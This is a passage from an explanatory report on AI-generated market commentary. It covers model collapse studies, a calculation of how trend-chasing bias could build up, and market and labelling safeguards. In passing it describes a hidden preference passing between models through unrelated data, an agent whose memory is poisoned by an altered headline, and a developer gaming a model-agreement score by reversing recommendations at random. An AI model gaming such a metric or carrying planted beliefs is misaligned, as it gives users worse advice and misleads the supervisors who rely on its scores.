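Statisticians usually correct the 1% bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. This keeps the average variance across chains of models constant, but only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them. After 50 generations, half of all chains would still have less than about 60% of the original variance. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that even with the corrected formula, the variance eventually shrinks to zero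 with probability 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the result for a single chain is the one that matters, since nobody can afford to train many chains of large models and average them.

A sample of 100 may be realistic for a small company like the instrument maker, which might get only a hundred articles a year, even though a web crawl contains billions of pages. Sampling error could therefore matter for that company, even if it is irrelevant for Apple. With a billion opinions, the loss per generation would be negligible.

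### Keeping the old data

The outcome is very different if step 3 adds the new opinions to the old ones instead of replacing them. The table shows the expected variance in each case as a share of the original variance.

| Generations | New opinions replace the old | New opinions join the old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |

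The second batch makes up only half of the pool, so its sampling error moves the fitted centre half as far. The variance lost is proportional to the square of that movement, so the second round loses 0.25% instead of 1%. The third loses 1/9 of 1%, the fourth 1/16 of 1%, and so on. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the total loss stays below 1.65% however many generations follow.

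Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, show that the same limit applies to a large family of statistical models, where the error never exceeds about 1.645 times that of the first model. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove a slightly looser limit for bell curves, where the loss can at most double for batches of any size.

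Developers can also avoid collapse by making each batch of data larger than the last. If every batch were twice as large as the one before, the total loss would stay under 2% even if they discarded the old data. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, proves that simple models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the old data.

Even without collapse, the synthetic opinions add no new information about investors. After 50 generations the pool contains 5,000 opinions, 4,900 of them synthetic, but its average is no more accurate than the average of 62 real ones. For a company that people have stopped writing about, more AI recaps would make the corpus look more informative without improving the model.

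### The dispute over language models

Shumailov and colleagues named the phenomenon in a 2023 preprint, and their later *Nature* paper is still the best-known demonstration of it in language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They then had that model write a synthetic version of the articles, fine-tuned the next model on that version, and repeated the process for nine generations.

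The researchers measured the damage by perplexity on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The first model's perplexity was 34, and training on synthetic text raised it by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed 10% of the original articles back into each generation's training data, the damage was minor.

One prompt in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* is about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled but recognisable passage about churches. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

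In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping the old data helps real models as it helps the bell curve. They trained four small language models from scratch on short children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, but if the earlier stories were kept, every later generation was at least as good as the first. Models trained on a purely synthetic pool as large as the accumulated one also got worse, though more slowly, so pool size doesn't fully explain the benefit.

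GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this test, so the "real" data were already synthetic. In a similar test on pictures of faces, the models slowly got worse even with accumulation, and seemed to stop drawing minor details such as glasses.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They studied linear regression, where the test error is approximately

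error = noise × (number of weights / number of examples) + *p*² × *c*²

Here *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² measures how far the synthetic data's pattern is from the real one. More examples shrink the first term but not the second, so the error eventually stops falling. "Collapse" here means that larger training sets stop helping, while the model itself doesn't get worse.

With 1% synthetic data, the second term is a ten-thousandth of *c*². If the noise and *c*² are equal, the term doesn't matter much until there are about 10,000 examples per weight. At 24%, which Visokay and colleagues estimate is the share of crawled pages with AI text, the term is almost 6% of *c*². The researchers also trained GPT-2 models on a mix of real and synthetic stories, and even moderate synthetic shares slowed the gains from more data. They expect those gains to stop eventually, but the experiment doesn't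 show this.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of this disagreement is over the definition of collapse. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare data and the appearance of invented data. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The paper reporting it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

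It is just as ambiguous whether the accumulating bell curve has collapsed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. By this definition, a pool of 5,000 opinions that is only as informative as 62 natural ones has collapsed, even though its error barely grew.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that existing web data isn't deleted after a model is trained, so they consider experiments that replace all the data unrealistic. They don't expect web text to ruin future models, but they do expect models to lose some rare material, though they don't know how much or how quickly. Schaeffer and Koyejo, a co-author, also worked on the accumulation study, so they aren't neutral, but their point about deletion is hard to dispute. The rare material matters for market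 commentary because it includes writing about crashes and small companies, and the views of analysts who disagree with everybody else.

### Fresh human writing

People still write about markets, and Turgeman and Tirer's main result is about this more realistic case. In their version of the bell curve, every new batch mixes real and synthetic samples that the model can't tell apart. The fitted curve converges to the true one as long as the real share of each batch stays above some fixed level, however small. It also converges if the real share falls towards zero slowly enough.

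How fast the error shrinks as data is added depends on whether most samples are synthetic. Below half, it shrinks as fast as with purely real data, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it shrinks more slowly as the synthetic share rises. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data at 90% synthetic and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%, which is impossible in practice. Graphite estimates that about half of new English articles are mainly AI-written, which is close to the share where this slowdown begins, at least if developers don't filter.

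Other recent work is less reassuring. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that developers need more human data than earlier research implied, and that a small fixed share is not enough. Time may explain part of the conflict, since a bell curve that eventually recovers can still be badly wrong for the first twenty generations. According to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier experiments found that a small synthetic share can be harmful, harmless or useful, depending on the set-up. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, stayed stable with 90% fresh data in each round.

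Developers have been training on web text written after ChatGPT's launch for some time, and their models are still improving quickly. This informal evidence rules out a rapid, general collapse, but improvement on average could hide a loss of rare material about small companies.

### Many models sharing one pool of text

In all these experiments a model learns from its own ancestors, but a model trained on the web reads text by every company's models. Wang describes this with an epidemic model. It contains two populations, bodies of text and AI models, and each member is either clean, contaminated or cleaned up. Contaminated models infect text by publishing, and contaminated text infects models in training. As with a disease, the outcome depends on a reproduction number:

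*R*₀ = √[(rate models infect text × rate text infects models) / (rate text leaves the infected group × rate models leave it)]

Contamination dies out if its reproduction number is below 1, and spreads to a steady level if the number is above 1. The monthly rates in Wang's baseline are 0.216, 0.340, 0.119 and 0.090, which give a reproduction number of 2.62. An optimistic scenario gives 1.10 and a pessimistic one 6.63.

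Wang calls these numbers illustrative, and they are mostly assumptions. Text leaves the infected group at a rate of 0.119 largely because Wang multiplied a detection rate of 85% by a guess that 12% of platforms use detectors. The model also treats contamination as all or nothing, but Wang never sets the threshold above which quality measurably suffers. An *R*₀ of 2.62 therefore implies that AI text is likely to persist in training data, which few people doubt, but it doesn't show that the text will do much harm.

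Wang's experiments are more informative about harm. He fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, then repeated the process for seven more generations. Each time, he started again from the original GPT-2 and trained it on the previous model's output mixed with new human text in fixed proportions.

| Synthetic share | Perplexity at the start | Perplexity after seven generations |
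|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| 25% | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| 50% | 33.5 | 35.9 |
| 75% | 33.5 | 38.6 |
| 100% | 33.5 | 126.9 |

The model got about 7% worse when half of its training text was synthetic. When all of it was synthetic, perplexity almost quadrupled, and the variety of word pairs in the model's output fell by nearly half. Keeping only a quarter of the text human prevented most of the damage, which agrees with Shumailov and colleagues' result for 10% of the original data.

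Wang also tested whether text from several models does less harm than the same amount from one. With purely synthetic text, using five sources instead of one reduced the damage only slightly, from 87.6 to 85.6 extra points of perplexity. When half the text was synthetic, Wang detected no difference. All the sources were versions of GPT-2, so the test is weak evidence about a pool written by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) draws a more favorable conclusion about variety.

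A shared pool matters more for the second half of claim 7, that models become more alike. If two developers each retrained a bell curve on its own samples, both curves would narrow, but their centres would drift independently and would typically be more than $4 apart after 50 generations. Each model would become less varied, but the two would be less alike. If both trained on one common pool, their centres would drift together and they would end up with the same error. Web crawls are closer to a common pool, because most developers start from similar archives.

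Actual web text gives only weak evidence of convergence. Satharasi and Iyengar measured how similar English Wikipedia articles were to one another from 2013 to 2025 and found a steady rise. They attribute the early part of the rise, which predates public use of language models, to older translation and text-cleaning software. They didn't retrain any models, so they couldn't measure how the similarity affects a model.

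### Wrong and outdated facts

A false fact can do harm within one generation of training. AI-written articles often contain invented claims, as Russell and colleagues found in newspapers. If an AI recap invents a quotation from the instrument maker's chief executive, and nobody else covers the company that day, the next model's training data will have nothing to contradict it.

In a closed loop, an error can also replace the correct version by chance. Suppose 100 pages cover the contract and five give the wrong date. Each new model replaces them with 100 pages of its own, choosing the date for each page at random, in proportion to how often each date appeared in the previous set. Eventually every page gives the same date. Shumailov and colleagues show that a version's chance of becoming the only one equals its original share, so the wrong date has a 5% chance. Reaching a single date would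 take about 40 generations on average, which makes this a minor worry compared with an error that no other page contradicts.

Real language models usually give the most common version of a story rather than picking one at random, which suppresses rare mistakes but makes common ones permanent. A model could therefore repeat an error found in fifty rewrites of one faulty wire story, even if two accurate reports contradict it.

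A model can also become less accurate while its writing remains fluent. Myakala and colleagues call this a divergence between fluency and facts and attribute the finding to earlier experiments on language models. This is a problem for investors, who can notice bad grammar more easily than a wrong profit figure.

Recaps cause a similar problem by giving outdated facts a new date. A model whose knowledge ends in 2025 might write in 2027 that the instrument maker depends on a customer it has since lost. A later model trained on that page would get the claim from recent text. In the United Airlines case in 2008, software made nearly the same mistake when it treated a six-year-old article as new.

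An assistant with web search can easily correct a factual error, such as a wrong date, by checking a company filing. A bias towards the recent trend is harder to correct this way.

### A lean that accumulates

In the bell-curve examples, a model's errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so fresh data gradually cancel them out. A lean is different because it always goes in the same direction. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Taori and Hashimoto with the general idea that a model's outputs can enter later datasets and amplify its distortions.

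A simple calculation shows how far this could go. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it measures the lean by the extra weight that a forecast puts on the latest month's return. Suppose each model learns whatever extra lean, *x*, is in its training text and then adds a further lean, *d*, of its own, so that its commentary leans by *x* + *d*. If this commentary makes up a share *s* of the relevant text for the next model, and human writing with no extra lean makes up the rest, then

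*x*(next generation) = *s* × (*x* + *d*)

The lean stops growing when *x* is the same before and after, which happens at

*x* = *sd* / (1 − *s*)

The table uses a *d* of 0.1, so each model adds one percentage point to its forecast for a stock that has just risen 10%.

| Synthetic share of relevant text | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
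| 24% | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.244 | 0.586 | 0.900 |

At a 10% share, the recycled text adds about a ninth of what the model adds by itself. At 50%, it doubles the model's lean. At 90%, it would eventually add nine percentage points to the forecast for the stock that rose 10%, though reaching half of that would take about seven generations. If *d* is the mismatch in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the extra error in that formula is the square of the first step, *s* times *d*, so their result is roughly the one-generation version of this one.

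The relevant share is the AI-generated share of commentary on each company, not of the whole web. It might be well under 24% for Apple and close to 90% for the instrument maker. But a model probably doesn't learn a separate forecasting habit for each company, so the effective share is likely somewhere in between.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and changing them can matter more than changing *s*.

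**The lean might not be positive.** A model might only reproduce the average lean of its text, in which case *d* is zero and nothing accumulates. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o extrapolated more sharply than people, which suggests a positive *d*, though the comparison was rough. If fine-tuning made models contrarian, as it did with Qwen3-32B, *d* would be negative and the lean would build up in the opposite direction.

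Keeping old text in the archive nearly solves the problem with the bell curve, but it only slows the growth of a lean. If all the text accumulates and half of each new batch is synthetic, the extra lean in the tenth model's training text is 0.065, compared with 0.1 without accumulation, and it still approaches 0.1 in later models. If every new page were synthetic, the lean would keep growing slowly without limit.

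**Developers filter.** The formula for the accumulated lean is equivalent to *d* times the ratio of synthetic to human text, so deleting half of the synthetic text halves the lean, whatever the synthetic share, as long as the filter doesn't also delete human writing.

After learning from the corpus, a model is trained further on sample answers and ratings. If this training removed half of the lean before the model published anything, the 90% case would settle at 0.08 instead of 0.9. The drop is this large because the correction repeats in every generation. But if the people rating the answers like confident stories about momentum, it would increase *d*.

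Human writers aren't independent of AI commentary. A journalist who starts from an AI summary may pass on part of its slant in an article that any detector would classify as human. The true *s* would then be higher than the measured value.

Training data also include tables of prices, which show what happened after each rise and would give a model little reason to expect rises to continue. These tables correct the commentary only weakly because monthly returns are so noisy, and the correction would be weaker still if AI commentary fed back into prices.

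The lean could also grow because each model exaggerates the majority view in its training text, rather than adding a bias of its own. Suppose 60% of human comments after a rally are bullish, and a model trained on them writes with a "temperature" of 0.5, a setting that makes likely words even more likely. With two possible answers, this squares the odds, so 69% of the model's comments are bullish. A second model trained only on those comments would be 84% bullish, and a third 96%. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list such settings among the causes of collapse because they remove rare material from the text used to train the next model. Human text again limits the effect. If 24% of the comments in each generation were synthetic, the mixture would settle at about 64% bullish and the models' own comments at about 75%.

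Filtering out every trend-chasing sentence might not stop a later model from learning to chase trends. Xie and Hu describe experiments in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate data unrelated to owls, and trained a second model on that data. The second model also came to prefer owls. This happened only when both models started from the same original model, so recaps written by one company's assistant probably wouldn't pass a hidden preference to another company's model. A developer that trains new models on its own older models' output has more reason to worry. Xie and Hu leave open whether such traits survive several generations of models.

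### An experiment on market commentary

The experiments above used Wikipedia articles, children's stories, Shakespeare and pictures. They measured how well later models predict text or draw faces, which isn't the same as how they react to a price rise. A test of claim 7 for markets could reuse most of the same methods:

1. Take an open model whose training data end before ChatGPT's launch, and collect human-written market articles from several years before that date.
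2. Give the model real headlines and prices from the first year and have it write commentary on them.
3. Mix this commentary with human articles from the same year, at synthetic shares of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 90%, and train a new copy of the original model on each mixture.
4. Have each new model write commentary for the next year, and repeat for at least five generations, both with and without keeping the old text.
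5. After every generation, show the models unnamed series of returns and measure the weight they put on the latest one.

The chains with no synthetic text are the control. A further control would use AI commentary that describes companies but omits their price moves. If the weight on recent returns also rose after training on that text, the cause would be AI writing in general rather than trend-following commentary. To test whether models become more alike, the researchers could start chains from models made by two different companies and check whether their errors become more correlated when they share a pool. They could also plant a few invented facts in the first year's commentary and count how many survive.

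If the recursion above is roughly right, the weight models put on the latest return should rise with the synthetic share and, at low shares, level off after a few generations. If that weight stays at the control's level even when 90% of the training text is synthetic, models are probably reproducing the emphasis on the latest return in their training text without increasing it.

With five shares, five generations, two ways of handling old text and three repetitions, the experiment needs 150 training runs. If each run cost the few hundred dollars that Gao and colleagues spent on fine-tuning, the total would be tens of thousands of dollars, plus the cost of generating the commentary. The main weakness is that a few thousand market articles have far more influence in fine-tuning than among billions of web pages. Finding no effect would therefore be strong evidence against the training loop,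 but a positive result would need a second experiment that trains models from scratch.

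## Safeguards in markets

Market authorities can't control what enters a training corpus, but they can act on the trades that commentary sets off. Regulators and exchanges built most of their tools before language models existed, in response to crashes with other causes. The tools work the same way whatever started a price move, which is useful because nobody can tell from an order whether its sender had read an AI summary.

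### Trading halts and price limits

A trading halt interrupts the processes described in claims 4 and 5. It stops trading after a large, fast price move, so the move can't immediately prompt more trades, and it gives people time to check the news. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. They added limits for individual shares after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

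| Where | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| US, whole market | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| US, whole market | The fall reaches 13% | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| US, whole market | The fall reaches 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| US, large companies' shares above $3 | Price moves 5% from its average over the last five minutes | Five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
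| US, most other shares above $3 | The same, at 10% | The same |
| Mainland China, main boards | Price moves 10% from the previous close | No trades beyond that price until the next day |

EU law requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a sharp move, but each exchange sets its own thresholds.

These rules can limit price swings caused by false news. The US limits for single shares would have paused trading in United Airlines in 2008 after a fall of 5% or 10%, long before the fall reached 76%. The false report of a tariff pause in April 2025, however, did not trigger a market-wide halt, because the S&P 500 was never down 7% and the rule does not cover rises.

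None of these safeguards stops a slow feedback loop. The surgical instrument maker's 8% jump on Tuesday would have stayed inside a 10% band even if it had taken only five minutes, and Wednesday's rise was under 3%. A share that gains 1% a day is 22% higher after 20 trading days, and it never triggers a pause because the average price that sets the band rises with it. China's daily limits apply over longer periods, but they can spread one jump over several days, and the recaps then have another rally to report each day the share hits its limit.

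Commentary also continues while trading is halted. During a five-minute pause, readers can still ask an assistant what happened, and a halt after a surge is itself news. The pause weakens the feedback loop only if people estimating the share's value make better use of the time than people reading about the surge.

### Order checks and stop switches

Pre-trade risk checks act earlier, on claim 4. A broker's software compares each order with preset limits on price, size and the customer's total exposure, and rejects any order that breaks them. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required such checks since it adopted its Market Access Rule in 2010. The EU's equivalent, RTS 6, also requires firms to test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time, and have a stop switch that can cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once.

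On 1 August 2012, old code on a server at Knight Capital, a US broker, began sending unintended orders. In 45 minutes the firm made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. Staff didn't know which program was at fault, and one of their attempted repairs made things worse. A switch that stopped all the firm's trading would have limited the loss without staff having to find the fault first.

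Neither tool does much about a crowd of readers. If 10,000 people each buy 20 shares of the instrument maker at $54, they spend $10.8 million, but each order is only $1,080 and passes every check, and there is no algorithm to stop. A broker could refuse the orders, as Robinhood did when it restricted purchases of GameStop in January 2021 after its clearing house demanded more collateral. That decision led to many lawsuits and a congressional hearing.

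Autonomous agents fit the rules better, since a firm runs them, but they can fail in ways a stop switch doesn't fix. Ren and colleagues describe a fictional agent that reads an altered headline about an Nvidia upgrade, stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive, and buys 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that. Each order could be well within the agent's limits. Cancelling the orders would leave the false belief in its memory, so it might buy again once restarted.

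In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced their long-standing guidance on model risk, which tells banks how to validate and monitor their models. According to Ren and colleagues, the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. An AI agent that trades for a bank therefore falls outside the main US standard for checking models. Its orders must still pass the broker's checks, because the Market Access Rule applies whether a person or a program wrote the order.

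By contrast, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), in its briefing on algorithmic trading, holds a firm fully responsible for algorithms it buys from others and extends expectations about governance and explainability to AI. In both places the rules apply to regulated firms, so they usually don't cover a general-purpose assistant's answer to a question about a stock. The SEC's closest attempt to address such commentary was a 2023 proposal on brokers and advisers whose software steers investors in the firm's own interest, which it withdrew in June 2025.

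### The Bank of England in 2026

The Bank of England has discussed herding by AI agents more openly than any other central bank, and its tone changed within about a year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, a brief from the news service MNI). Hall named herding as a threat to watch.

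In June 2026 Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank was running simulations with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. The project, called Logos, places agents built on language models in a simulated market, where, Business Quarter reports, they act as portfolio managers.

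Breeden hoped the simulations could also test remedies. One is to write public policy goals into an agent's objectives, for example by penalising it for selling into a panic (my example). Another is a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This would be much harder to build than a firm's own kill switch. Exchanges would need to know which orders came from AI, and stopping them all would also remove the agents that were buying because the price had fallen too far.

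In October, the Bank of England was considering turmoil caused by AI as one option for its next system-wide stress test, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). An ordinary stress test checks whether each bank would survive a shock. A system-wide test runs in rounds, so that firms respond to one another's responses, and can reveal that they all plan to sell the same asset to the same few buyers. This makes it one of the few official tools suited to correlated responses. The Bank had not made a decision, and its current test, on private markets, runs into 2027.

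In November, Hall gave a stronger warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The committee published its own assessment two weeks later. Business Quarter reports that the committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

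The same article cites an October survey by the Bank and the FCA. Among financial firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These figures cover every kind of financial work, so the share of firms with agents that trade freely is probably below 2%.

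All of this is research, monitoring and warning, and the international bodies are at a similar stage. The Financial Stability Board, which opened a consultation on responsible AI adoption in June, has drawn up 12 practices covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. These should make each firm's models safer, but well-governed firms can still all sell at the same time. The IMF's 2024 report came closer to addressing this risk when it suggested that authorities review their circuit breakers and margin rules for fast, AI-driven moves. Margin rules limit how much traders can borrow to buy shares, so unlike halts, they also restrain a slow loop by reducing how much enthusiastic traders can buy.

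### Measuring whether traders move together

A regulator who wanted to know if AI users were trading alike could start with a measure that Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny introduced in 1992. For one stock over one period, such as a quarter, it is

*H* = |*b*/*n* − *p*| − *A*

Here *n* is the number of traders in the group who were net buyers or net sellers of the stock, and *b* is the number who were net buyers. *p* is the share of buyers across all stocks in the same period, which allows for times when the whole group is putting money into the market. *A* is the average gap between *b*/*n* and *p* that would arise by chance if every trader decided independently. Without it, small groups would seem to herd even when they didn't, since ten coin tosses usually don't split five and five.

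Suppose that half of all the group's trades in a quarter are purchases, so *p* is 0.5.

| Buyers | Traders | Gap from 0.5 | Expected by chance (*A*) | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.123 | −0.023 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.123 | 0.177 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.287 |

Six buyers out of ten traders is less lopsided than chance would produce on average. Eight out of ten is more lopsided, and 800 out of 1,000 is far more lopsided than chance would produce. If traders act independently, *H* should average close to zero across many stocks and periods. The 1992 study found an average of 0.027 among managers of US pension funds. If half of all trades were purchases, about 52.7% of managers would be on one side of a typical stock and 47.3% on the other, which is very little herding.

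The name is misleading in the vocabulary used here because *H* picks up both herding and correlated response. It is also positive if eight out of ten traders bought because the hospital contract really was good news.

A more serious problem for AI commentary is that *H* can miss uniform optimism completely. If AI users bought nine times out of ten in every stock, *p* and each stock's share of buyers would both be 0.9, so *H* would be about zero. Zhang's three models came close to this pattern, since they recommended buying almost everything. The remedy is to take *p* from investors who don't use AI. If half of their trades were purchases, the AI users' *H* would be almost 0.4.

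None of the live-trading studies described so far applies the measure, because they lack the data. It requires a count of the separate traders buying and selling each stock, plus a label for those who used AI. The outage studies have trades but not the accounts behind them, and Ecker's team had users' questions but not their trades. Simulations have both the counts and the labels, but they usually include only one stock, so there is no sensible *p*.

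Investment firms in the EU already report their transactions to regulators with a code for any algorithm that made the investment decision. The code doesn't identify the language model behind the algorithm, but an additional field could, and a regulator could then calculate *H* for all the agents built on one company's model. This data would still miss people who read a summary and place the order themselves, unless a broker and an AI company matched their records.

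### Requiring different models

One way to reduce the risk of everyone getting the same answer is to make investors use different models. A regulator could cap the share of a firm's decisions, or of a whole market's, that depend on one provider. This would address the second half of claim 3, that readers act in the same direction. No large market seems to have such a rule, though officials worry about concentration. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers among the factors that raise operational risk.

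A cap would probably work for operational risk. Providers have separate outages and bugs, so a faulty update would hit only part of the market. A cap would be less effective against similar opinions, because models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. Three assistants that read the same five articles about the instrument maker are also unlikely to disagree, whoever built them.

A better rule might target the models' answers. Supervisors could run every widely used model through the same invented market scenarios, as Ross and colleagues did with seven models, and publish how often each pair agrees. A firm could then choose a second model that answers differently from its first. But requiring low agreement would invite cheating. A developer could lower its model's agreement score by reversing a tenth of its recommendations at random, which would make the market look more diverse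 while giving every user worse advice.

### Supervising the answer and reading the filings

The remaining safeguard is the user. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a 2026 working paper from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, tests two common pieces of advice for users, to check the model's work and to give it official documents. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's IBEX 35 index by how likely they were to beat the market that month. For each set of scores, they calculated the return from buying the top five companies and betting against the bottom five.

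One study compared three ways of getting scores from a model. The simple prompt asked only for scores. The structured prompt set out twelve measures, from price-to-earnings ratios to news sentiment, with a weight for each. In the third approach, a person checked the structured answers one by one and made the model correct its mistakes. The average monthly return above the index was 0.35% for the simple prompt, 2.24% for the structured prompt and 3.04% with supervision.

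The models' answers contained many errors. One used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, for the travel-technology firm Amadeus IT. Others combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, or treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign when it usually means that a share is cheap. Sometimes a model acknowledged an error but kept using the wrong number. The answers read well despite these errors, which the researchers call a "fluency trap". Errors became rarer over the ten months but didn't disappear.

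I would trust the list of errors more than the returns. Beating the index by 3% a month compounds to more than 40% a year, which hardly any professional achieves for long, and ten months is a short record. Supervision also didn't improve the models' accuracy in predicting whether a company would beat the index, which was 57.1% with supervision and 57.9% with the structured prompt alone. Some supervised sessions ran past the first trading day. The models were told to ignore later news, but the person correcting them may already have seen how the month was going.

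Official filings helped most with the weakest prompt. The researchers uploaded each company's filings from the previous month, asked for a second score, and averaged the two scores. The free version of Gemini couldn't read attachments when the study began, and DeepSeek often failed to get through long ones, so the average for ChatGPT and Perplexity gives the cleanest comparison.

| Monthly return above the index, ChatGPT and Perplexity | Without filings | With filings |
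|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | −0.1% | 1.8% |
| Structured prompt | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Structured prompt with supervision | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that filings improve results even for sophisticated prompts. That is true of the average across all three approaches, but with supervision, Perplexity improved from 3.5% to 4.0% while ChatGPT must have got worse. Differences of this size over ten months could easily be due to chance.

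The study didn't measure whether this advice would make commentary follow the trend less, which matters more for the price loop. Filings should help in principle. The instrument maker's announcement would give the size of the contract, which a reader needs to arrive at $52, and it wouldn't mention the jump in the shares. Using the announcement acts on claim 2 by replacing that day's enthusiastic articles with a document written before the jump. However, filings are often out of date, since annual and half-yearly reports come out one or two months late.

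The structured prompt can make each investor more careful, but it can also make their choices more alike. It gives 9% of the score to price momentum and 12% to recent news sentiment, both of which tend to rise with the share price, and 20% to valuation ratios, which look worse as the price rises. These effects roughly offset each other. But if a regulator or a popular website recommended one such template, thousands of people would apply identical weights to the same 35 companies and buy much the same five.

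Supervision also takes a lot of work. The researchers in the study individually reviewed up to 1,400 scores, covering 35 companies, four models and ten months. Few people investing in their spare time would do a fraction of this, and Breeden thinks that having a person approve everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic even for financial firms.

### What the limits cost

Trading halts can cause the rush they are supposed to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index hit both levels on the first day. Three days later the market closed again after about 15 minutes of actual trading, because investors who feared being locked in hurried to sell as soon as the pause ended. The regulator dropped the rule that evening.

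Trading pauses can also make it harder for people to correct a price. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). With so many of the underlying shares paused, dealers struggled to work out what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

The broader objection is that AI commentary may do more good than harm. Some of the evidence on headlines and hedge funds supports this, and a limit on AI use would remove part of the benefit along with the trend-chasing.

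In the small model of the price loop, that could backfire. Suppose a restriction cut the loop gain from 0.3 to 0.2, but also halved the correction rate, from 0.1 to 0.05, because some of the people it affected had been using AI to work out what companies were worth. A $1 mistake would peak a little lower, at $1.15 instead of $1.20, but after ten rounds 67 cents would remain instead of 32. These numbers are invented, and nobody has estimated how much AI contributes to the loop gain or the correction rate in a real market.

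## Safeguards for text and training data

Safeguards can also apply to the commentary itself rather than to trading. The website that publishes an automatic recap of the instrument maker's rally could apply them, as could the software an assistant uses to retrieve the recap or the developer that trains a model on it.

### Labels and marks at publication

The broadest rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. It requires companies that provide AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on the systems' output, so that software can identify the text as AI-generated. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to inform the public on matters of public interest must also add a label that readers can see.

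Both duties started on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, didn't change their substance. It did postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duties cover providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

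In July the European Commission (2026) published guidelines that settle many cases relevant to market news. AI summaries need a mark because the guidelines treat a summary as new text, but AI grammar corrections and translations don't. The guidelines also count financial developments as matters of public interest if people might debate them.

| Commentary | Mark from the AI provider | Visible label from the publisher |
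|---|---|---|
| Automatic recap on a public website that nobody checks | Yes | Yes |
| AI summary on a newspaper's site, checked by an editor | Yes | No |
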